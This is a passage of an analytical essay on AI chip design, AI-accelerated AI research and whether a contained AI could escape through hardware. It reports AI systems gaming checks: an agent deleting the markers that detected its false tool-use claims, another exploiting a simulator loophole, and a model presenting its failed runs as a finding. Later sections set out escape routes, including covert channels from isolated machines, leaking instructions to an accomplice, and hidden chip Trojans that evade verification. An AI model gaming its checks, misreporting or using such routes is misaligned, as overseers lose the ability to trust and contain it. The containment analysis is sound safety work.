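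The hardest errors to find were in the stored values. A circuit can save a result to memory before the next part of the chip is ready to accept it. If that part is busy for a few clock cycles, the circuit saves the result again, leaving an extra entry in memory, but the current token is still correct. In a small decoder that Wang and colleagues built to show this, the memory was first wrong at step 2, the scores for possible next tokens at step 5, and the chosen token at step 6, so a test that compared only the first five tokens would have missed the error.

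Better feedback helped a great deal. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied what agents learned when a test failed, with 384 attempts under each condition:

| What the agent learned | Accepted designs |
|---|---|
| Only that the output was wrong | 144 (38%) |
| Also whether any stored value was wrong | 208 (54%) |
| The first wrong stored value and its location | 295 (77%) |

The most detailed feedback also cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5. The agents could often repair a fault once they knew where it was, so much of their difficulty was in finding it.

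Even accepted designs had hidden faults. Wang and colleagues tested 69 of them on 32 new sequences of tokens each, some of which involved resetting the chip partway through or making it wait for memory. Forty-five designs failed at least one sequence within the number of steps they were supposed to handle. The designs got 2,123 of the 2,208 sequences exactly right, but a chip company that had manufactured one of the 45 would have a faulty product. Only nine of the 85 failures came from new text alone. The rest came from resets, delays and other unusual conditions, which test suites tend to leave out.

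Three reference designs passed every sequence. People had either written them or reviewed and corrected them after an AI drafted parts. The sample is small, but it suggests that human review still helped.

More thorough testing can help, and AI can do some of it. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents add features to BOOM, an advanced open-source processor. The modified designs then completed a standard set of programs totalling more than 25 trillion instructions. *VeriSegue* (2026) describes an AI system that generates tests. On one processor, and without retraining for it, the system's tests covered 24 percentage points more of a checklist of behaviours than an earlier tool's did.

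All of these methods assume the AI is trying to design a correct chip, not just to get a passing score. That assumption has already failed at least once. ScienceToStartup, which summarises research papers, reports that ArchAgent, an AI system for designing parts of processors, found and exploited a loophole in a popular simulator. The simulator's makers had expected its users to be people acting in good faith. Cui and colleagues isolate their agents from the design tools, partly to stop them copying the answers, but say they do not guard against a malicious model. Whether anyone could trust a chip designed by such a model is a harder question, and it matters most if the chip is part of a barrier.

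### Layout

Software has laid out chips for decades. Synthesis tools turn RTL into a network of logic gates, and other tools decide where to place the gates and how to connect them. An AI agent mostly runs these tools, reads their reports and changes the design when the result is too slow or too large. Design Conductor laid out several versions of its processor in full before choosing one. Its successor tried many combinations of tool settings for a circuit that adds and subtracts numbers. The resulting circuit reached a higher clock speed than the commercial equivalent from Xilinx, the maker of the FPGA.

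Gains measured before layout may not remain after it. The AIChipBench agents did not lay out their designs, but the researchers did so afterwards. Of 569 designs that had met the benchmark's target for improvement, 74 no longer met it after layout, although 33 designs that had missed the target now met it.

AlphaChip is the best-known AI system for chip layout and one of the oldest. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in *Nature* in 2021, before it had that name. It did floorplanning, the step of deciding where a chip's large blocks should go. It placed one block at a time and learned from a score that estimated the length and crowding of the wires. The paper reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used it for its own AI chips. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, says the time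 required fell from months to hours.

Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, reimplemented the method and found that a commercial tool and a much older optimisation technique generally did as well as it or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as the original work did, and had given it far less compute. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum by its authors, who also released a pre-trained version of the model. The dispute was hard to settle because outsiders could not rerun the original tests, which used Google's confidential chip designs.

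AlphaChip handled one step of one stage, and newer agents attempt far more, so the dispute is weak evidence of what AI can do now. But it is a good reason to be wary of Redwood's and Frostbite's efficiency figures until independent engineers have tested them. AlphaChip's creators have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, which Huxiu reports was valued at $4 billion after raising money in January 2026.

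### Tape-out and fabrication

An AI-written design has reached tape-out, though on a small scale. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person, using consumer subscriptions, directed a group of AI agents to design a small RISC-V processor. In August 2026 Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which combines many people's small designs into a single manufacturing run. The whole project, including software for the chip, took five weeks, and no human wrote any of the RTL.

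Hickey used mathematical proofs as well as tests. The agents wrote proofs that parts of the design met their specifications, and Lean, a proof-checking program, accepted or rejected each one. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case of the statement it proves, but someone still has to judge whether that is the right statement to prove. In the first version submitted, only 32% of the circuit elements that store data came from machine-checked work, and the rest came from ordinary code that the agents had written. Hickey left it to a human to decide what the chip should do, read what the agents had proved, and perform any irreversible step, which the agents could only prepare.

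OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models, had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. It credits its engineers' close work on hardware and software together, its partner Broadcom's expertise, and its own AI models, which sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI does not say how much each contributed, so the nine-month figure doesn't show how much time AI saved.

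OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes AI's role more specifically. Models helped engineers explore ways to implement the design, and to change, measure and check it faster. They also improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip. After the first chips arrived, newer models wrote some of the low-level programs that run on them, and these ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Unlike Redwood's figures, these come from a manufactured chip, although OpenAI used each chip's published power rating rather than its measured power draw.

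OpenAI needed several other companies to make Jalapeño. Broadcom helped turn the design into silicon, Celestica contributed the circuit boards and racks, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The final checks before tape-out still used the industry's standard tools. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip is not designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. Not being designed for training also limits how directly Jalapeño could speed up AI development.

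### Can AI design better chips than people?

AI can already sometimes outdo people at designing individual circuits and writing the software that runs on chips. For a whole chip, the best evidence is Frostbite, which has beaten only a modest rival and only in simulation. AI's clearest advantage is that it lets one or two people do in days or weeks what used to take a team much longer. An AI could therefore meet a weaker form of the first premise by producing designs faster than people can examine them, even before its designs are better than theirs. Verkor's team already describes human review as the major bottleneck.

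Chip design is increasingly automated, but people still largely set the goals, decide whether a chip is correct and manufacture it. These roles may not all last equally long. People set the goals mainly because they want a chip for their own purposes, and Design Conductor 2.0 can already fill in much of the detail. They check the results because AI agents still miss faults, but the AIChipBench feedback experiment suggests that better debugging tools could quickly reduce this problem. Manufacturing is the firmest of the three limits on AI, because even a well-designed chip has to be made in a factory.

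## How much can AI improve AI, and does the improvement feed on itself?

Software improvements don't have to be manufactured, so when an AI finds a faster way to train models, its developers can start using it within days, perhaps to train the AI's own successor. Recursive self-improvement is therefore most likely to begin with software. But an AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process, because improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement increases research power by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

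### Improving existing code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved some of the software and hardware it runs on. People give it a program and an automatic way to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each altered version, and the best versions become starting points for more proposals.

With this method, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the code took up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a future AI chip. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, but a 1%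 saving does little to speed up the next improvement.

AlphaEvolve needs a problem that a computer can score, such as training speed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts by several AI models to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Two of them improved on their starting point by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered progressive resizing, which means training on smaller images at first, but neither tried it. Anthropic's Fable did, and set a new record. Fable's contribution was choosing the technique, which people had been using since at least 2018.

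### Proposing new architectures

Computer programs were proposing neural-network architectures years before language models could. These programs mostly searched through combinations of parts that people had chosen, and a few of their finds lasted. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google published *Primer*, the result of an automated search for changes to the transformer. Other developers later used one of those changes, squaring the output of a simple function inside the network, in their own language models.

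Language models had a larger role in ASI-Arch, a system that Yixiu Liu and colleagues described in 2025. The models read summaries of human research, proposed an architecture, wrote the code, trained a small version and analysed the result before trying again. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 hours of processor time, the system had produced 106 architectures that the team considered state of the art. All were forms of linear attention, which relates words to one another with less computation than the transformer's usual method.

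The team called its paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion with moves no expert had expected. Critics thought the comparison was hype. The gains over human designs were small, and the team measured them on models with at most a few hundred million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The team classified about half the ideas in the best designs as coming from the human papers, fewer than a tenth as original, and the rest as coming from the system's analysis of its earlier experiments.

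The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, including its tools and the way it checks its work, while the language model underneath stays the same. It is named after an older proposal for a machine that would change itself only when it could prove the change was an improvement. Zhang's team dropped the proof, which is rarely possible in practice, and tested each new version on programming tasks instead. The agent's success rate on one set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

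Testing an agent's changes instead of proving that they are improvements matters for containment, because the agent can raise its score by defeating the test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. The agent had in effect disabled a tripwire, though only because doing so raised its score.

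Neither system showed that an AI can design an architecture to replace the transformer in a leading model. An architecture that helps a small network may not help a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one, which is expensive.

### Doing original research

AI is much less impressive at work that can't be scored automatically. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating these tasks. One model, running a pilot experiment, set an output limit so low that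 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The next month's round included stronger models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem if a system has to judge its own improvements.

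A separate test compared AI agents with people working on the same research questions. According to R&D World, each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had six days, a $3,000 budget for running AI models, and web access. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents could solve the engineering problems, but they didn't produce original research good enough for a top conference. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models, but Epoch AI's results suggest that newer models still have this weakness.

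### How much faster is progress at Anthropic?

An AI with poor judgement can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic. A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October 2026, conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

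METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

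How much AI contributed to the speed-up is harder to check than the speed-up itself. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see the benchmark trend but not the estimates of algorithmic progress or the analysis of bottlenecks.

The trend has other possible interpretations. Including models from every developer lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A new kind of training can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought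 before answering.

Benchmarks are also becoming less useful. Models already answer most of the questions correctly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The evidence still seems best explained by a real acceleration, mostly due to AI. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, and the result was not what forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But so far people are using AI to improve AI, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although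 researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which the company can meet in two ways, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think is close. The other is to observe or expect two years of progress in one year, measured against the pace before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to continue towards even greater acceleration.

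On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

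The earlier evidence was very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold, while METR calculated that figures in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

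This threshold is much like one of Bostrom's ability tripwires, but there is a delay because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is over. Anthropic's October filing warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a version filed a week later added that this had already happened. Acting on expectations avoids the delay, but Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for others to judge them. It hasn't named the future models it has in mind or disclosed how much acceleration it expects from them.

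### How much extra research work does this imply?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Suppose software and training compute each used to supply half of the growth in AI capabilities. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Better software depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner,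 so by now the figure might be about ten. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, a milder version of the situation of Vinge's prisoner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about twelve times, but self-reports of this kind have a poor record. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) later reported some evidence of a real speed-up since then. It considered its data very weak, partly because lower pay had changed who took part and partly because programmers running several agents at once could not easily record their time.

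Anthropic's code output is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's post objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without necessarily finding good ones more often. Estimates of a twofold and a tenfold uplift have very different implications for how soon AI could be doing most of the research.

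### Three feedback loops

Everything Anthropic has accelerated so far is software. In 2025 Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguished three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms, architectures and training methods, which produce better AI.
- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI.
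- **Chip production:** AI helps to build and run the factories, which make more chips.

Forethought, a research nonprofit, expects the software loop to be automated first. That loop also has the shortest delay, which is the time needed to train a new model. The chip-production loop will probably be automated last and has the longest delay, because it requires building new factories. If the software loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, the software and chip-technology loops together might still sustain one.

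Hardware is slower to improve because a chip must be manufactured as well as designed. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months, half for design and half for manufacture. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, that half shrinks from 12 months to 1.2, but the whole cycle still takes 13.2 months, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. Even instant design would only double the speed, because manufacture would still take 12 months.

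The chip-technology loop also has a little-studied link between AI-designed chips and AI-written kernels, the low-level programs needed to make good use of a new chip. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) surveyed how language models help to build and run the systems behind AI. Most methods handle only one stage of the work, and they found no study that evaluated AI-written kernels on an AI-designed chip. Industry may be ahead of the literature, since OpenAI used its models both to help design Jalapeño and to write some of the kernels it runs, although people still connected the two stages.

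### A growth model

Economists who study innovation have a simple equation for research in which ideas get harder to find, and it applies naturally to the software loop:

dS/dt = c · S<sup>1−β</sup> · L<sup>λ</sup>

S is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute can do, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

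Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S. Substituting S for L and dividing by S shows that software's growth rate is proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. r is roughly the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles.

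With β = 1, the growth rate is proportional to S<sup>r−1</sup>. Ten doublings multiply S by 1,024. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A quarter of its starting value | About 10 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Four times its starting value | Just under 3 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the equation implies that software would become infinitely good in a little under four years. That is impossible because no algorithm can calculate without any computing, so r must fall at some point. Much depends on how far away such limits are.

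Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from the history of several kinds of software, and got about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. All these estimates extrapolate from human researchers, whose number grew slowly, to AI researchers, whose number could double in months.

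Even if METR's finding is exactly right, progress could still accelerate, because it speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the research, whatever the value of r. A company that went from automating a tenth of its research to automating half would progress faster even at r = 0.5. The value of r becomes decisive only once AI is doing nearly all of the research.

### Are compute and experiments the bottleneck?

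The model leaves out experiments. Researchers need training runs to tell whether an idea works, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, holding compute fixed halves the effective value of λ, and therefore of r. An r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and the acceleration dies out. If labour can't substitute for compute at all, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

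Defenders of the software loop reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Effective experiment compute then grows with S, and r goes back to 1.2. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

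How well these replies work depends on whether small experiments are good enough. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI developers to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They found that it could do so quite easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. For example, nobody can tell from small networks alone whether the ASI-Arch designs would help a large one.

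Recent evidence leans somewhat against a strict bottleneck. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. But that finding concerns a twofold speed-up, and a severe bottleneck could still appear at twentyfold. It is also not clear that today's models use experiments efficiently. One wasted 22% of its pilot runs, which would matter more if compute were the scarce resource.

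### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than Good, Chalmers or Bostrom provided, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. Intelligence may also grow more slowly than the resources behind it, as it did in chess programs, whose ratings rose only steadily while computing power grew exponentially.

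One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep the trend going as it had in the early 1970s. Ideas had become much harder to find, but r in the growth model was still about 5, well above 1, because the number of transistors doubled around 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times. That figure doesn't carry over to AI, since transistor counts don't measure intelligence, but progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns if research effort grows fast enough.

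The point about intelligence is harder to answer because intelligence has no agreed unit. Part of the answer is that the software loop can run without each AI becoming much cleverer, provided that a larger number of equally clever AIs can do more research. Epoch AI's results give reason to doubt this for the parts of research that depend on judgement, since a thousand copies of a model that can't pick out the key finding may all miss it.

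Thorstad's arguments are strongest against an explosion that continues until AI is far beyond human intelligence, but the argument about containment doesn't depend on one. At r = 0.8, with a first doubling in six months, growth slows from the start, but the same chips can still do 32 times as much AI work after 40 months. By then, a developer who had relied on slow chips to keep an AI weak would have lost most of that protection.

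## Could an AI get past physical barriers through hardware?

Better algorithms can help an AI get more out of slow chips, but they can't open a locked door or plug in a missing network cable. To get past physical barriers like these, an AI would need to affect hardware. It might find an unplanned use for the machine it runs on, or help design the machines that people use to contain it.

### Circuits that relied on unplanned physics

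The best-known evidence that a search process can find unplanned uses for hardware comes from *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The tones were square waves at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and the circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It occupied 100 cells in one corner of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and had no clock or other component for measuring time. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones change, so many people thought the task was impossible.

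A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then copied the best string into the next generation and made 49 more by combining and slightly altering existing ones, favouring high scorers. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials.

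To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze their outputs and checked whether the circuit performed worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells made a difference, and some of these did so even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested that they influenced neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

The circuit was also fragile. It worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during the run, but it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

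*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger result from an experiment by Paul Layzell. A similar program connected ten transistors through a board of electronic switches. Its task was to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats 25,000 times a second. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The board's printed metal tracks acted as an aerial.

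The scoring rule made this possible. A working oscillator was very unlikely to appear by chance, so Layzell gave some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. The amplified radio signals were strong enough, and steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement, to score well. Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

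### From strange circuits to escapes

An optimiser scored only on results may succeed through physical effects that nobody planned for, even without any knowledge of physics. A capable AI that knows electronics could look for such effects deliberately and might need far fewer trials. Babcock and colleagues speculated that an AI could use ordinary components as radios, and the radio circuits make this somewhat more plausible.

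However, both programs could rewire a real circuit thousands of times and measure the result each time, which a contained AI usually couldn't do. An AI on a sealed server might influence which calculations the server runs, and so its heat and power use, but it can't rewire the processor. It also can't tell whether a signal has reached anyone outside unless it receives some response. Practising in a simulation is a poor substitute because, as Bird and Layzell argue, whoever writes the simulation has to decide beforehand which physical interactions to include. They simulated an evolved oscillator, including the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated version didn't oscillate.

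Neither experiment produced an escape. The radio circuits picked up signals from outside, which is easier than getting useful information out to somebody.

However, security researchers have shown that software on a computer with no network connection can send information to a nearby receiver through physical side effects of computing, such as heat, sound or radio waves. These covert channels tend to be slow and short-ranged, and they need a receiver that can decode the signal.

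The speed of a channel limits what can escape through it. Suppose an AI's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and a covert channel carries 1,000 bits per second. Copying the weights out would take about 250 years, but a one-page message of 20,000 bits would take 20 seconds. Such a channel would be far more useful for sending instructions to an accomplice than for copying out the AI. Shielding and distance can slow it further, in line with Lampson's suggestion that people limit the rate of any leak they can't stop.

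The experiments also suggest keeping an AI that designs hardware away from reconfigurable chips, and from sensors that would let it measure its own physical effects, as a precaution. This would deny it the trial and error that both programs relied on.

### Why is an AI-designed chip hard to trust?

An AI that designs chips might not need to send signals through walls, because people would build its designs and install them inside the barrier. Nearly every software barrier depends on the hardware beneath it. For example, a sandbox relies on the processor to stop one program from reading another's memory. If the processor fails to do this under some rare condition, the program can read that memory despite the sandbox's rules, and monitoring software on the same processor may not detect it.

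Such a flaw could be accidental or deliberate. Engineers call a malicious circuit hidden in a chip a hardware Trojan. It can lie dormant until a particular condition occurs, so the chip behaves normally in tests. A weakness in a chip's circuits is also hard to patch after manufacture (*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, 2026).

Even accidental flaws in chips are hard to find. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey of 604 people by Siemens EDA, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took roughly half of project time. The survey doesn't establish why the success rate fell, though the chips now contain more processors and software that interact in more ways. Engineers eventually found these flaws, and presumably nobody had tried to hide them.

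A deliberate flaw may be much harder to detect. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale random simulation did not detect hidden flaws written with the help of language models. Researchers had asked for these flaws, so the result is evidence about what the models can do, but not about whether an AI would hide a flaw unprompted.

### What can checks establish?

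Testing can show only that a chip works in the situations tested. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers therefore test a sample, which is good for finding faults that appear often but bad for finding one that appears only in a rare state. Tests on a manufactured chip run much faster than simulations, but the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) notes that engineers cannot observe or control the chip's internal signals as they can in simulation.

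Formal verification uses mathematical proof, so it can cover every possible input to the adder at once. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) explains that a successful proof rules out a whole class of violations, but only for the design as modelled and under the stated assumptions. Formal verification works best on small subsystems and precise rules, such as a rule that an ordinary program can never gain an administrator's privileges. Proofs are rarely enough for a whole chip, because the number of possible states grows very fast with the chip's size and because software and attached devices are hard to model.

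Proofs checked in the program Lean covered only some of the circuits in the processor that Hickey designed with AI agents. Other programs had to check that later versions of the design, including the network of logic gates, still matched the earlier ones. Hickey treated semiconductor physics as outside the scope of the proofs. In the final layout, only about 13% of the logic cells could be traced by name to the machine-checked work.

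A proof about logic gates would have missed what made Thompson's circuit work, because unconnected cells have no effect on one another in a logical description. Ordinary digital chips mostly avoid this problem because engineers follow restrictive rules, such as making the parts of a circuit wait for a shared clock, which gives stray signals time to settle. Overseers could require an AI to follow the same rules and to use standard layout tools. The resulting designs might be less efficient, since Thompson's circuit was so small partly because it broke these rules.

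Another possible check is for a separate team to build the same part from the same specification, without seeing the AI's version, so that engineers can compare the outputs of the two. A hidden flaw in one version should show up when it changes an output, although that might not happen until the chip is in use. The comparison would not reveal a chip that gives correct answers while leaking information through its power use. It would also miss an error in the specification, because both versions would contain it.

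Independently made designs can also share faults. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Designs from two copies of the same AI model would probably be even less independent, so the second design should come from people or at least from a very different model.

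Inspecting a finished chip under a microscope addresses a different problem, whether the factory built what the designers sent. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, assumed that the original layout had no backdoors. One team made changes, and another compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their layouts without knowing where the changes were. The electronics site All About Circuits reports that the second team found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms.

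All three misses were on the most advanced chip, but sharper images might not be enough to prevent them. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images and found that some components with different functions looked the same on every chip. They say that designers can avoid using such components with little overhead. High-resolution inspection also usually destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. And if an AI had put a flaw in the layout itself, even a perfect inspection would miss it, because inspection only checks whether the chip matches the layout.

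AI can help search for flaws before manufacture. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a language model adapted to detect Trojans in circuit code. The model scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no missed Trojans and no false alarms. But the researchers built the dataset by inserting four kinds of Trojan, so the score doesn't show how well it would detect a kind nobody had thought of.

Using AI to check chip designs is already common. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. If the same model designs and checks a chip, it may miss the same mistake twice, and a model that had hidden a flaw would be unlikely to report it.

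These checks catch different faults, so they are worth combining. Together they could make accidental flaws rare, but they can't show that a large chip has no deliberate flaw when its designer understands the checks better than the people running them.

### Why designing is not making

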